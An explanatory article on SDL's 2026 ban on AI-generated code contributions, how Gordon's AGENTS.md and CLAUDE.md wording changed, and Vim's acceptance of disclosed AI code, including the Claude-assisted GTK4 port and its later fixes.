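# SDL's ban on AI-generated code and the AI-free forks of Vim

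## SDL, Vim and how outside code enters an open source project

Simple DirectMedia Layer (SDL) is a library that gives video games one interface to graphics, sound and input on many operating systems. Vim is a text editor that has been popular with programmers since the 1990s. Both are open source, meaning anyone may read the code, change it and pass it on. In 2026 both projects faced disputes over AI-generated code, which is code written wholly or partly by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Vim's maintainers, who approve or reject changes, accept such code and ask contributors to disclose it. In March, programmers who did not want it in their editor announced two rival versions, EVi and Vim Classic. In April, SDL's maintainers banned AI-generated code from contributions.

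SDL and Vim both depend on changes from people the maintainers have often never met. The disputes are about which changes to accept and what contributors have to promise about them.

### SDL and the games that rely on it

A game has to open a window, draw in it, play sound and register the player's button presses. Operating systems handle these tasks differently, so without a library, a studio would have to rewrite that part of its game for each one. With SDL, the programmer calls one function to open a window, and the library makes whatever call the player's system requires. SDL officially supports Windows, macOS, Linux, iOS and Android. Its developers write it in C, where a small mistake with memory can crash a program or open a security hole.

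Sam Lantinga started SDL and signs the readme of version 3, the current stable version. The readme, *Simple DirectMedia Layer (SDL) Version 3.0*, lists video players, emulators, Valve's games and many games in Humble Bundle's discount packages as software that uses the library. Ryan C. Gordon, another long-standing maintainer, also writes project policy.

On Linux the dependence on SDL goes further because Steam, Valve's online games shop, supplies the library to games. In SDL's *SteamOS* notes for developers, the maintainers ask studios not to ship their own copy with a Linux game on Steam, since the Steam program points each game to a known-good copy before launching it. When Valve fixes something in that copy, the games get the fix without any work by the studios, but they would also get any mistake Valve introduced.

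Valve delivers its libraries through the Steam Linux Runtime, which Collabora's *Introduction to the Steam container runtime framework* (2022) describes as a collection of containers, closed-off environments in which a game finds the same libraries whatever version of Linux the player has installed. GamingOnLinux (2025) reported that in version 4.0 of the runtime Valve had replaced the original SDL 2 with sdl2-compat, a translation layer that passes an older game's SDL 2 calls to SDL 3. Games written for SDL 2 therefore run on SDL 3's code in that environment.

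### Vim after Bram Moolenaar

Vim runs in a terminal window and lets users do nearly everything from the keyboard. Bram Moolenaar created it and ran it for more than thirty years, until his death on 3 August 2023, which LWN's *Mourning Bram Moolenaar* (2023) announced. Most changes went through him personally. He had named two co-maintainers, Christian Brabandt and Ken Takata, but he alone owned the project's organisation on GitHub, the website where many open source projects keep and discuss their code. His successors considered using GitHub's procedure for deceased users, but dropped the idea when they found that it would deactivate his account. His family gave them access when they needed to change a setting.

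Brabandt now leads the project. LWN's *The state of Vim* reports the talk he gave at a Vim conference in Tokyo in November 2024, and it contains most of what outsiders know about how the work is organised. One experienced contributor retired soon after Moolenaar died, and several others became maintainers. None of them is paid for the work. Donations, which came to about €90,000 in 2023, go to ICCF Holland, the charity Moolenaar founded. Brabandt called maintaining Vim a full-time job, and he does it alongside another one. He also merges most changes himself, because every change raises Vim's version number and two people merging at the same time get in each other's way. When he went on holiday, fellow maintainer Yegappan Lakshmanan took over.

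The SDL and Vim codebases are almost the same size. Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, counts 429,712 lines of C in SDL 3.4.2 and 434,134 in Vim 9.2.0119. Each has far more code than a newcomer can get to know in a few evenings, and only a handful of people know it well.

### One change, from a contributor's machine to a release

Suppose a player finds that a game crashes when she unplugs her controller, and she traces the fault to SDL. Following SDL's guide for contributors, she copies the whole codebase to her own GitHub account. She downloads that copy and fixes the faulty function without reformatting any other code. She records the fix as a commit, a saved change with a message whose first line should be no longer than 50 characters. Then she runs SDL's automated tests to check that her change hasn't increased the number that fail.

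She uploads the commit to her copy and opens a pull request, a proposal to add her change to the official code. GitHub's servers try to build SDL and its tests on most of the supported systems. So far, the maintainers have spent no time on her change.

To open the pull request, she fills in a template. The one that Gordon (2026) added to *sdl2-compat* on 3 September begins with a box to tick. By ticking it, she confirms that she wrote the code, that she releases it under SDL's licence, and that it contains nothing from other sources, including AI-generated code. The maintainers can see which lines changed, but they mostly have to trust that she wrote them herself and didn't generate them with an LLM.

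A maintainer then reviews the change, thinks about cases that the tests do not cover, and may ask for corrections, which the player adds as further commits to the same pull request. Only someone who knows the surrounding code can review it properly. If the maintainer is satisfied, he merges the change into the official code, and the project then has to keep it working whether or not the player ever contributes again. Some weeks or months later, the maintainers publish a numbered release. Debian's volunteers package it, Valve can bring it to Steam, and the player's fix reaches other users, including people who have never heard of SDL.

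Vim accepts changes in a similar way but is less strict about what contributors must promise. They may open a pull request or send the change to a mailing list. Vim's maintainers ask for a test that fails before a bug fix and passes after it. Anyone who offers a change agrees by doing so to its distribution under the Vim licence, with no separate agreement to sign. The maintainers recommend but do not require adding a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name and address. This line refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short declaration also used by the Linux kernel, which states that the sender has the right to submit the code under the project's licence.

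When a contributor leaves out the sign-off line, Brabandt usually adds it while merging. This keeps the project's records uniform, but it means that a sign-off in Vim's history doesn't prove the contributor made the declaration. Some contributors only sent in a patch, and the maintainer presumed the declaration.

### Permissive and copyleft licences

A licence sets the terms on which other people may use, change and redistribute the code. SDL has been released under both of the main types, so one imaginary studio can illustrate both.

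SDL's current licence, the zlib licence, is permissive. People who reuse the code must not claim to have written the original, must mark altered versions as altered and must leave the licence text in the source. Otherwise, they can do almost anything with it. A studio can rewrite half of SDL 3 for its own game and sell the game without publishing the rewritten code.

According to EncycloSearch's *Simple DirectMedia Layer*, SDL was under the GNU LGPL, a copyleft licence, before version 2.0.0. Anyone who distributes a modified version of copyleft software must use the same licence and make the source code available. If the studio had modified that older SDL and shipped it, it would have had to provide its customers with the source of the modified library, but not of the rest of the game. The GPL is stricter than the LGPL and extends this requirement to the whole program that includes the code.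 The Linux kernel's developers still use the GPL, and the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* requires all contributions, with or without AI help, to be compatible with version 2 of that licence.

Under either type, contributors can license only what they have the right to license. If the player with the faulty controller had copied her repair from a former employer's private code, ticking the box would not have put it under the zlib licence. The employer could object, and SDL's maintainers would have to find and replace the lines, while other people's games would already contain copies. For that reason, SDL's template combines authorship and licence in one statement. AI-generated code does not fit that statement well, because the contributor did not write the code and may not know what the model drew on.

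### Forks, fork points and backports

GitHub calls the player's personal copy a "fork", but that copy is only used to send a change back to the project. In the dispute over Vim, the word has its older meaning of a separate project that starts from a copy of another project's code and is then developed independently. The best-known example is Neovim, which split from Vim in 2014. The project that a fork was copied from is called its upstream, so Vim is Neovim's upstream.

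The fork point is the exact version from which the copy starts. It is easy to identify in Vim because every change is numbered. A fork that starts at version 9.1, released on 2 January 2024, has that version's features and bugs but nothing that Vim's maintainers merged afterwards. For people who want an editor without AI-generated code, the fork point determines how much of Vim's recent code they keep.

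It also determines how much work they take on. Suppose Vim's maintainers discover that a very long file name can crash the editor, and they fix this in two lines. The fork has the same fault, since it copied the code. But if the maintainers have rewritten the surrounding function since the fork, the fix will not fit the fork's older version. Somebody then has to backport it, which means working out what the fix does, writing an equivalent for the old function and testing it there. The longer the two projects develop separately, the more often a simple copy fails. In his Tokyo talk, as LWN reported, Brabandt made a similar point about moving changes from a fork to the original project, saying he was not sure how many of Neovim's changes could come to Vim.

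### Coding agents and AGENTS.md

A programmer can ask an LLM for a function in a chat window and paste the answer into a file. A coding agent does more of the work, because it is an LLM inside a program that lets it read a codebase, edit files and run commands. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes its own test setup in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as a model plus software that supplies tools and feeds the results back to the model over many steps. Asked to fix the controller crash, an agent might search SDL's source for the code that handles unplugging, change it, run the tests, read the error messages and try again until the tests pass. With the right permissions it can also open the pull request, and a person may have checked every line before then or none of them.

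AI agents changed quickly during 2026, so an objection made in April applies to the agents available then. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This was up from 23 per cent in March, although researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR found in November that the newest models could finish software tasks that would take a person about a working week, but still did worse than people where success depended on judgement and no automatic check existed.

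METR's figures don't apply directly to SDL or Vim. The working week is a rough measure because, as Faisal notes, METR mostly estimated how long people would take on its newer set of tasks. For most tasks in its earlier set, METR timed skilled people who were new to the work. They were closer to first-time contributors than to Lantinga or Brabandt, who might finish the same job much sooner. Those earlier tasks also had an automatic test of success, while a pull request has to satisfy a maintainer as well.

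A coding agent working in an unfamiliar codebase needs to know how to build the program, which tests to run and what style to follow. Programmers used to write this down separately for each product, in files such as CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's coding agent reads. AGENTS.md, a plain text file in a project's top folder, is a common replacement. Developers of several competing agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules, worked on the format, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md* page dates its first commit to 19 August 2025. More than 60,000 open source projects use it, according to the format's own website. A large project can have several of these files, and the one nearest the code the agent is editing takes precedence. An explicit request from the agent's user overrides them all.

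SDL's maintainers turn AI agents away using a file format designed to help them contribute. When Gordon added the tick-box to sdl2-compat, he also added an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md with identical text, which asks people not to use generative AI in any contribution to SDL.

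## SDL's ban and how its wording changed

Gordon wrote a rule on AI for the main SDL library in April 2026, five months before his September text for sdl2-compat. He changed it three times in five days and copied it to two related libraries in May. His main reason for banning AI-generated code in April was the licence. By September he was writing about art and human contact, and he had widened the ban to any use of generative AI.

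### The request for a policy

The April rule began with a request for an AI policy in issue #15350, a public thread on GitHub. According to AI Minor News' *SDL Bans AI-Generated Commits to Prevent Project "Contamination"* (2026), developers objected to tools such as Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, on ethical, environmental, copyright and health grounds. Signs of AI use in two earlier code reviews, #13277 and #12730, had prompted the discussion.

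AI Minor News is weak evidence for who objected to what, because an AI writes its articles and the site does not guarantee their accuracy, although a human operator checks them. There is stronger evidence linking the issue to the ban, because Gordon's first commit message included "Fixes #15350", a phrase that makes GitHub close the issue.

GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one sequence, so both reviews belong to pull requests opened more than 2,000 entries before #15350. AI had turned up in SDL's reviews well before the project had a rule about it. Contributors can use Copilot to write code, and reviewers can use it to comment on code that a person wrote, but in April Gordon banned only AI-generated code.

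Programmers who argued about the issue elsewhere quoted one reason for the ban, that SDL cannot accept AI-generated code under the zlib licence because nobody knows where the code comes from. AI Minor News lists four objections, of which Gordon put only copyright in the policy.

### 10 April: no reasons and no exceptions

Gordon's first policy commit (2026) added 20 lines to SDL, divided between a new AGENTS.md and a note in capital letters at the top of the pull request template. He wrote in AGENTS.md that the project rejects any pull request containing any amount of code from an LLM, other generative AI or "anything other than a human being". He told people in the template not to open a pull request if an AI agent had written or helped write their code. He gave no reason in either place.

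AGENTS.md also required contributors to disclose any AI-generated code they submitted, even though the project refuses all such code. Perhaps Gordon hoped that people who ignored the ban would at least disclose it.

The note in the template was a hidden comment. Contributors saw it while filling in the form, but it did not appear in the published pull request. They did not have to confirm anything, so a maintainer could not tell from the pull request whether its author had read the note.

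Two example contributors can serve as tests of this wording and the later versions. The first has a game that crashes whenever it plays a certain sound. She gives Claude part of SDL's source code and asks what could be wrong. Claude suggests that one function reads past the end of a buffer, a block of memory set aside for data. She confirms this and writes the fix by hand.

AGENTS.md probably allowed her to submit the fix, since Claude wrote no part of it. The template is harder to apply, because she would not have known which function to change without Claude, and she could reasonably wonder whether that counts as assistance. If she decided not to submit the fix to be safe, SDL would lose a correct repair.

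The second contributor never consults a model, but he uses autocompletion. When he types "SDL_Create", his editor searches the names in SDL's source and offers "SDL_CreateWindow", which he accepts. The last six letters didn't come from a human, so on a literal reading he broke the rule. Read that way, the rule would also ban a table of key codes that a programmer generated with a ten-line script, though Gordon probably didn't intend to ban either.

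### 11 April: the licence and false reports

About 33 hours later, Gordon replaced nearly all of this, crediting "excellent feedback". He kept the ban on AI-generated code and added an explanation. He wrote that such code draws on sources of unknown origin, so it may be incompatible with the zlib licence, or may bring in conflicting terms if it includes code from other projects.

A contributor might ask an LLM for code to support a new controller and get back thirty lines that closely match a GPL driver she has never seen. If a maintainer merges them, studios may unknowingly ship GPL code, and its owner could demand the source of their games. Gordon wrote that this could happen but cited no case of it in SDL.

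His argument applies to code that ends up in the library, not to a remark such as "this function reads past the end of the buffer", which nobody copies into SDL. So Gordon allowed people to use AI to look for problems, provided that humans write the solutions.

That exception would make little sense if he had been acting on the environmental or ethical objections raised in the issue. A model uses electricity whether it finds a bug or fixes one, and a person who objects to how companies train these models would object to both uses.

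The permission may also cover AI reviewers, since Gordon wrote that AI could identify issues "with contributions to this project". A maintainer who runs Copilot on a pull request is using AI for that purpose. If Copilot was acting as a reviewer in #13277 and #12730, the new policy did not restrict the practice that had led people to ask for a policy.

Gordon also complained about bug reports. He wrote that the maintainers had found that AI frequently "hallucinates" issues, meaning that it describes faults that do not exist or do not matter in practice. He gave no numbers or examples. He asked people to understand what the AI had told them and to confirm the problem independently before filing a bug report or opening a pull request, but he did not ban AI-assisted reports.

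He also replaced the note in capitals with the tick-box that he later copied to sdl2-compat. The separate demand for disclosure disappeared. The box covers more than AI, so a contributor who pasted in a function from a friend's project could not truthfully tick it, even if the friend had used the zlib licence.

The contributor with the crashing game now knew that she had to confirm the fault was real, for instance by playing the sound again with a memory checker running to detect invalid reads. Then she could write her fix, tick the box honestly and send it.

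Her position would be less clear if Claude had also described the fix, for example by telling her in plain English to compare the position in the buffer with the buffer's length before reading. She would type the check herself, but the idea would not be hers. Gordon wanted solutions "authored by humans" and did not specify whether the human has to do the thinking or only the typing. If the rule exists because of the licence, typing should be enough, because an English sentence about checking a length contains nobody else's code.

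### 12 to 16 April: a definition and a file for Claude

On 12 April, Gordon defined "AI" as a large language model, named ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Grok as examples, and put the same definition into the tick-box. This was the important change for the contributor with autocompletion. The rule now clearly did not cover an editor that looks up function names or a script that prints a table, since neither is an LLM.

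The ban covered Copilot, which also does autocompletion. It can suggest the rest of a name or line, or a whole function, while the programmer types. Gordon set no minimum length, so a contributor who accepts even one line from Copilot can no longer tick the box truthfully. If he uses Copilot to finish "SDL_Create", he gets the same letters as he would from older autocompletion, but they now count as AI-generated code. No reviewer could see the difference, and the licence argument hardly applies to a function name that is already in SDL. Gordon could have exempted short completions, but then he would have had to set a maximum length.

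On 15 April, Gordon changed "AI may not be used" to "AI must not be used" in AGENTS.md at the suggestion of Sean Barrett, a programmer known for a collection of small C libraries. "May not" can mean either "is forbidden to" or "possibly does not", and the file had used it in both senses. Gordon kept the phrase further down, where he had written that AI-generated code "may not be compatible" with the licence.

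The next day, Gordon added a CLAUDE.md file because he had learned that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did not read AGENTS.md by default. The file contained a greeting to Claude and a request to read the instructions in AGENTS.md. In the commit message, Gordon joked that he had thought these things were supposed to be less complicated than dealing with humans.

The greeting lasted about an hour and a half. Somebody told Gordon that Claude put "look at AGENTS.md" on its to-do list instead of reading the file first. An agent working in that order could write a fix before reading the rule against it, so Gordon copied the whole policy into CLAUDE.md. He considered a symbolic link, a small file that redirects a program to another file, but it would have been the only one in SDL's repository. He plans to delete CLAUDE.md if every agent starts to prefer AGENTS.md. Until then, the maintainers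 have to keep the two copies of the policy identical.

Programmers who had followed the issue reported a problem with ChatGPT too. Someone there had asked it for a pull request that would break SDL, and it had not read AGENTS.md. The maintainers had already decided on the ban, so the experiment was not their reason for it, but it shows that a policy written for agents had no effect on at least one of them.

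If the first contributor opens SDL's source in Claude Code and asks it to find the crash, the agent now starts by reading the copy in CLAUDE.md, which allows it to look for problems but not to generate code for contributions. It might then explain the fault and leave the repair to her. She could still tell it to write the fix, because a user's explicit request overrides these files, but then she could not honestly tick the box.

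### How programmers took the ban

Phoronix's *SDL adds policy to forbid LLM AI generated code contributions* reported the ban to Linux users and mentioned SDL's place in the Steam Runtime. An AI-written article on AI Minor News praised SDL for keeping out "tainted" code and predicted that other prominent projects would follow. In his drier April texts, Gordon worried about which licence applied to the code and wrote nothing about purity.

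Some programmers who discussed the ban online thought a maintainer should judge a change by what it does and ignore how the contributor made it. Others replied that he has to read the change before judging it, and that this is harder with AI-generated code because it usually follows a project's style. Bad code from an LLM can look tidy until the reviewer works out what it does, whereas a beginner's bad code often looks bad. One programmer, who used AI heavily and supervised three recent hires, was considering a ban for them too. He thought SDL's ban made sense as a temporary measure, until people calmed down about AI-generated pull requests.

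Several critics doubted that the maintainers could enforce the rule. Its defenders answered that honest people can at least learn from it what the maintainers want, and that a maintainer can cite it when rejecting a change. Gordon's commits don't mention any pull request that the maintainers refused under the rule. The two reviews cited in the issue cannot be examples, because both pull requests were open long before the rule existed.

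One critic asked sarcastically whether SDL would forbid IntelliSense next. IntelliSense is Microsoft's name for autocompletion in its editors. Its traditional form works without an LLM, so Gordon's definition of 12 April had already excluded it from the ban, although the objection would have been fair against the text of 10 April.

A more serious challenge concerned Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, often with short pieces of code. The critic asked why people had been free to paste in strangers' answers if the trouble with AI-generated code is its origin. Another programmer pointed out that most of those answers carry a Creative Commons licence with a copyleft condition, so SDL should not accept them either. He had searched SDL's source for references to the site and found only one exact copy of an answer, whose author had released it under more permissive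 terms. His search would have missed any answer pasted in without a reference. Still, somebody had traced the one copy he found to its author and settled the licence, which a contributor usually cannot do with code from an LLM.

Some also predicted that people would fork SDL and improve it with AI. Sceptics asked who would have the time and skill to maintain such a fork. One, who described himself as pro-AI, said he heard this prediction whenever a project banned AI and had never seen it come true. Vim, by contrast, was forked by people who did not want AI-generated code.

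Others blamed GitHub, whose owner, Microsoft, promotes Copilot heavily, and suggested that SDL move to Codeberg, a non-profit alternative based in Europe. Moving might not help for long, though, as one commenter reported that somebody had just filled an open branch of TinyCC, a small C compiler hosted elsewhere, with AI-generated commits.

### May: SDL_net and SDL_mixer

On 10 May Gordon added the policy to SDL_net, a companion library for network connections, and that evening to SDL_mixer, which plays and mixes sounds and music. He copied AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md verbatim from the main library. Only the tick-box differs, because it names the library receiving the code.

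For a month, a contributor could have used an LLM to write a change for SDL_mixer without breaking any rule in that library's own repository, though SDL's rules already banned this for changes to SDL. If the first contributor had traced her crash to SDL_mixer in late April, no written rule there would have required her to confirm the fault or write the fix herself, but from 10 May she would have had to do both.

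Gordon copied the whole text, including his complaint about false reports. That sentence begins "We have found", but its presence in SDL_net is not evidence that anyone had sent false reports about SDL_net. It describes what the maintainers had seen by 11 April, most likely in SDL itself.

The maintainers also applied the rule to other branches, which are parallel versions of the same code. They copied the 12 April policy change to a second branch of the main library and did the same with the policy for SDL_net. The branch for SDL 2, the older version, also contains an AGENTS.md and a CLAUDE.md, so the policy covers fixes to old releases too.

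### September: "We want our code to be art"

Until 3 September, sdl2-compat had neither a pull request template nor an AGENTS.md. Gordon had copied the April text in May, but this time he wrote a new one of 11 lines, a little over half as long.

In it he asks people not to use generative AI "in any way" when contributing to SDL. He no longer mentions unknown origins or false reports, and he has dropped the permission to use AI to look for problems. Instead he writes: "We want our code to be art. We want to interact with real humans." He accepts that some people find AI useful, but writes that "we want to connect with you, not your computer".

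The commit message has only a title, so we can only guess why Gordon changed his reasons. People could dispute the April reasons on the facts. A contributor could claim that her model had learned only from code with permissive licences, or show that AI bug reports had become accurate, and then ask Gordon to relax the rule. But the September text expresses a wish for art and human company, which she can't refute. In the online arguments of April, one programmer had complained that people who advertise software as free of AI care more about process than results, and another had replied that caring about the process distinguishes a master from an amateur. Gordon's September text reflects the second programmer's view.

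The new reasons also explain why the rule now covers more than code. A bug report written by an LLM cannot bring GPL code into SDL, so the licence argument gave Gordon no grounds to refuse it. But a maintainer who answers such a report is partly talking to a machine, and Gordon now asks people not to submit AI-generated comments either. This could be awkward for a contributor who writes poor English and uses ChatGPT to turn her notes into a readable report. The April text did not forbid this, as long as she had confirmed the bug. Gordon would now presumably prefer that she write the report in her own English, even with mistakes.

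Contributors still have to tick the box about the licence, so he did not abandon it altogether. He softened his wording in one respect. In April, Barrett had persuaded him to write that generative AI "must not" be used, but the new wording is "should not".

Under the April policy, a contributor could find a crash with Claude and write the fix by hand. If she does this in sdl2-compat, she breaks the opening sentence of the new policy, because she used an LLM to prepare her contribution. She might point to the later sentence about AI-generated comments and code, since she submits neither, and if she writes the report herself, the maintainers get the human contact they want. But "in any way" is hard to read as allowing her use of Claude.

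She may never learn of the problem. The pull request template contains only the tick-box and spaces to describe the change and link to an existing issue. It has no question about how she found the bug and no link to AGENTS.md. She can truthfully tick the box and submit her fix without seeing the wider rule, which is in files that coding agents open more often than people do.

Little has changed for contributors who use autocompletion. They can still use their editors to look up function names, since that involves no generative AI, but Copilot suggestions of any length remain forbidden.

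Although Gordon wrote of contributing "to SDL", he made this change in sdl2-compat, and release 3.4.12 of the main library still carried the April policy. The difference matters because sdl2-compat runs on top of SDL 3, so when a game written for SDL 2 crashes on Steam, the fault may be in either library. A player who asks Claude to find the fault has already broken the September rules if it is in sdl2-compat, but has followed the April rules if it is in SDL 3.

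## How Vim came to accept AI-generated code

Vim's maintainers had a rule on AI more than three months before SDL's did, and it allows the AI-generated code that Gordon forbade. On 31 December 2025, Brabandt added a short section headed "Using AI" to Vim's guide for contributors (*Update Contributing.md on the use of AI*, 2025). He asks contributors to disclose any use of AI. AI-generated code must follow Vim's code style, which an automated test checks, and contributors should check the project's other automated tests for failures. They should also test their changes properly and not combine unrelated fixes in one pull request.

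Only the disclosure requirement is specific to AI, since changes written by hand also need the right style and working tests. Brabandt did not define AI, say where to disclose its use or threaten to reject changes from people who don't disclose it. The contributor with the crashing SDL game would have more freedom if she found a crash in Vim. She could let Claude write the fix as well as find the fault, as long as she disclosed this and tested the result.

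Brabandt also did not mention the licence, which was Gordon's main concern in April. If Brabandt keeps adding missing sign-offs himself, he may vouch for AI-generated code whose origin nobody knows.

### Copilot, CodeRabbit and a guide for agents

Vim's maintainers also use AI to review changes. On 26 March 2026, Hakkadaikon suggested in *Vim PR review using CodeRabbit* (2026) that they install CodeRabbit, an AI service that summarises each pull request and comments on its code. Contributors could then fix the faults it found before a maintainer spent time on the change. Hakkadaikon had tried it on a copy of Vim and linked to the result.

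Brabandt asked whether CodeRabbit was better than "the current copilot integration", so Vim was evidently already using Copilot. He found CodeRabbit a bit verbose and was worried that it asked for write access to Vim's code. Anyone who took over a service with that access could alter the editor. Hakkadaikon confirmed that CodeRabbit needed write access and said that at least 10,000 companies used it, but conceded that Vim might not need CodeRabbit if Copilot's reviews were good enough.

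A month later, on 26 April, Brabandt added a 325-line AGENTS.md to Vim that tells coding agents how to prepare a patch the maintainers will like. Gordon had finished telling agents not to contribute to SDL ten days earlier. The commit is titled *No guidance for AI coding agents* because Vim's commit titles have to state the problem, not the solution (Brabandt, 2026).

Much of the file lists conventions that newcomers would otherwise learn by being corrected. For example, agents should release memory with `vim_free()` because it accepts a null pointer. They should avoid recent features of C, since Vim still has to build with an old compiler on OpenVMS, an operating system from the 1970s. They should not convert `TRUE` to `true` across many files because the newer form looks tidier.

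Brabandt also tries to prevent mistakes that LLMs are notorious for. An agent should reproduce a bug before claiming it exists, and read the code before describing what it does, rather than rely on what the model learned in training. It should make the smallest change that works. It should ask its user before pushing code to a server or using the network.

Brabandt also made a "Co-Authored-By" line in the commit message the accepted way to disclose AI use, and many Vim commits now have one naming Claude. His instructions for AI agents require a sign-off, which the general guide only recommends, so the rules are stricter for patches written with an agent that follows them than for patches written by hand.

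### GTK4 support, written with Claude

The best-documented example of AI-generated code in Vim is a new version of gVim, the graphical edition that runs in its own window instead of a terminal. On Linux, gVim draws its menus, buttons and scrollbars with a library called GTK. gVim supported GTK2 and GTK3, but not the current GTK4, which works so differently that patching the old code would have made it messy.

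Yasuhiro Matsumoto, known as mattn on GitHub, wrote separate code for GTK4 support. mattn (2026) disclosed in the opening message of *Add --enable-gui=gtk4 support (PR #19815)* that he had developed the change with Claude Code. He was already familiar with the project and had enough access to its tracker to reopen other people's issues.

He opened the pull request on 25 March, the same day Drew DeVault announced Vim Classic in *A eulogy for Vim* (2026), and it was merged in May. DeVault was reacting to earlier and smaller uses of AI, including a patch Brabandt himself had prepared to replace an outdated way of loading gVim's icons. Vim's commit log (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the patch's co-author.

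GitHub's first notice for the GTK4 change overstated its size, at 36 files, because it included 14 commits for an unrelated feature that Matsumoto had added by accident and later removed. The main file had about 2,800 lines on the first day. Herm-an's Workshop (2026), a blog that praised the change, puts the full change at 7,200 lines when it was merged, which would be under 2 per cent of Vim's C code.

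In his opening message, Matsumoto listed a dozen missing features, including menus, the toolbar, the clipboard and the find-and-replace dialog. A little over eight hours later, he had uploaded code for most of them. In his first comment, Brabandt wrote "wow, very nice" and asked for a screenshot.

Other people then built and tried the program. Foxe Chen, a frequent contributor, could not compile it at first because Matsumoto had merged two files and left the list of their functions incomplete. Chen also wanted the new code to focus on Wayland, the successor to Linux's old system for displaying windows, X11. By midnight Matsumoto had removed the last direct use of X11.

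Ruben Gonzalez did the most testing in the thread. He found that one setting crashed gVim immediately, and Matsumoto traced the crash to a function that called itself endlessly. In another test, gVim froze at the prompt to save a file. The graphical version of the prompt worked, but its buttons were labeled "on" and "no" instead of "Yes" and "No". The code was reading the labels after releasing the memory that held them, a type of mistake that can create a security hole in other circumstances. Matsumoto fixed the freeze and the labels about two hours after Gonzalez reported them.

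Another exchange went less well. Matsumoto added a line to gVim's launcher file that he said lets a desktop match the window to the right program. Reilly Brogan answered that desktops use the file's name for that. Matsumoto repeated his explanation, Brogan told him he was mistaken, and the line stayed in. Matsumoto did take Brogan's advice to stop forcing every computer to use the slower drawing method.

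Another user pointed out that on GNOME, a popular Linux desktop, Vim built without X11 would lose direct access to the system clipboard when run in a terminal. Matsumoto agreed that the concern was valid, blamed GNOME for the limit and suggested workarounds.

On 16 May Brabandt asked whether the change was ready. Over about the next two hours, Matsumoto uploaded 13 more fixes, including ones for a small memory leak and a printing option that was at risk. The first is titled "Potential fix for pull request finding", which looks like GitHub's automatic wording, so an AI reviewer probably found at least that problem. Two days later Brabandt asked again, and Matsumoto replied that users might find new bugs but he thought it was okay to merge.

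The people in the thread mostly ran the program and reported what happened. They hardly discussed individual lines of code, although Brabandt may have read them before merging. No commit title mentions a new automated test, which Brabandt's AGENTS.md requires for new functionality. A graphical interface is hard to test automatically, and Matsumoto had started a month before that file existed.

### What went wrong after the merge

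Linuxiac's *Vim Text Editor Lands Opt-In GTK 4 GUI Support* reported that the GTK4 code arrived in patch 9.2.0501 and that GTK3 remained the default. People had to enable GTK4 when building Vim, which should have limited the damage from any bugs.

Several problems turned up within days. Brogan noticed that the build instructions left out some of the new files' dependencies, and Brabandt corrected this in patch 9.2.0503 (2026). The installation guide told people to install GTK3 to get GTK4, according to *fix GTK4 package name in src/INSTALL* (2026). Brogan also found that the build still pulled in X11 libraries the code no longer used, and Matsumoto fixed this with Claude in patch 9.2.0511 (2026).

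Meanwhile, the packagers of Fedora, a large Linux distribution, had switched their gVim to the experimental GTK4 interface. On 23 May, Steven Falco (2026) reported in *GTK4 not working properly under XFCE on Fedora 44* that a routine update had left him with the wrong window size and font, and that the text vanished when he resized the window. Going back to the GTK3 version fixed these problems.

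Brabandt closed the report the next morning, thinking that patch 9.2.0521 (2026), another repair made with Claude, had solved the problem. Falco built the newer version and still had the problem. Matsumoto reopened the report eight minutes after Falco asked, and offered a new fix 17 minutes later. It also failed, and Brabandt could not reproduce the fault on his own machine. Falco then noticed that he had no scrollbar. In patch 9.2.0556 (2026), written on 28 May, Matsumoto repaired the scrollbars, which the code had handled as if they still worked the way they did in GTK3.

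That is fast for volunteers, but someone with the right computer still has to try each quick, AI-assisted repair. In this case Falco tried them, including the two that failed.

The program also failed to compile with older versions of GTK4, such as the one in Debian's 2023 release. Matsumoto had written in his first message that the code needed GTK 4.10, but the script that checks a system before building did not require that version until patch 9.2.0546 (2026).

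Chen did much of the later work. In *Use GtkSnapshot for rendering instead of Cairo* (2026), he proposed replacing all the drawing code with code that uses the graphics card. In *Refactor gui_gtk4_f.c* (2026), he reorganised a file to make it easier to read and moved the text area inside the frame where he thought it had always been meant to go. In June he added clipboard formats that the GTK3 version had and the GTK4 version lacked.

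gVim still had bugs with window sizes in August. In *Resize immediately on size_allocate() call* (2026), Hirohito Higashi, another regular contributor, described a bug that had made gVim narrower each time the user split a window. A few days later he fixed another that made gVim open two lines too short, and credited Claude Opus 5 in patch 9.2.0966 (2026).

No one can tell how many of these faults come from Claude, because Vim has no handwritten GTK4 interface for comparison. A programmer working without AI could have made all the same mistakes, though the work would probably have taken longer than eight hours. The blog Herm-an's Workshop claimed that Matsumoto "understood every line", but it offers no evidence, and the misplaced text area and the argument over the launcher file give reason to doubt it. Matsumoto did stay and fix problems. If a stranger had sent the same 7,200 lines and then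 disappeared, Brabandt and Chen would have had to make all the repairs themselves.

### Objections

People argued about AI on Vim's tracker before the project had a rule on it. In October 2025, Enno asked in *vim9script llms.txt* (2025) for a file that would help LLMs write Vim9 script, the newer of the two languages for extending Vim. Models tend to use the older language because their training data contains far more of it. Brabandt doubted that a file repeating the existing documentation was worth maintaining.

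D. Ben Knoble objected more broadly that it would be a misstep to tie Vim too closely to any technology that text editing does not need, "LLMs especially". He also warned that even including AI features can turn users away. Anyone who wanted such a file could maintain it separately, and the project could adopt it later if it proved useful. Brabandt closed the request in November as not planned.

Brabandt later accepted an AGENTS.md, although somebody has to keep that up to date too. Unlike the help file, it helps people change Vim itself, and it may save the maintainers from repeating the same corrections. This answers Brabandt's 2025 objection better than Knoble's, since users who dislike AI may be more upset by AI-generated code in the editor than by a help file for those who want it.

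Rudra (2026), in *Vim Classic is a Vim Fork for People Who Want Their Editor AI-Free*, reports another dispute, in which people on the tracker accused a contributor they suspected of using LLMs and one of Vim's maintainers pushed back. DeVault later cited that thread in his case against Vim. A disclosure rule helps somewhat by letting honest contributors say what they did, but it cannot clear someone who denies using AI and is not believed.

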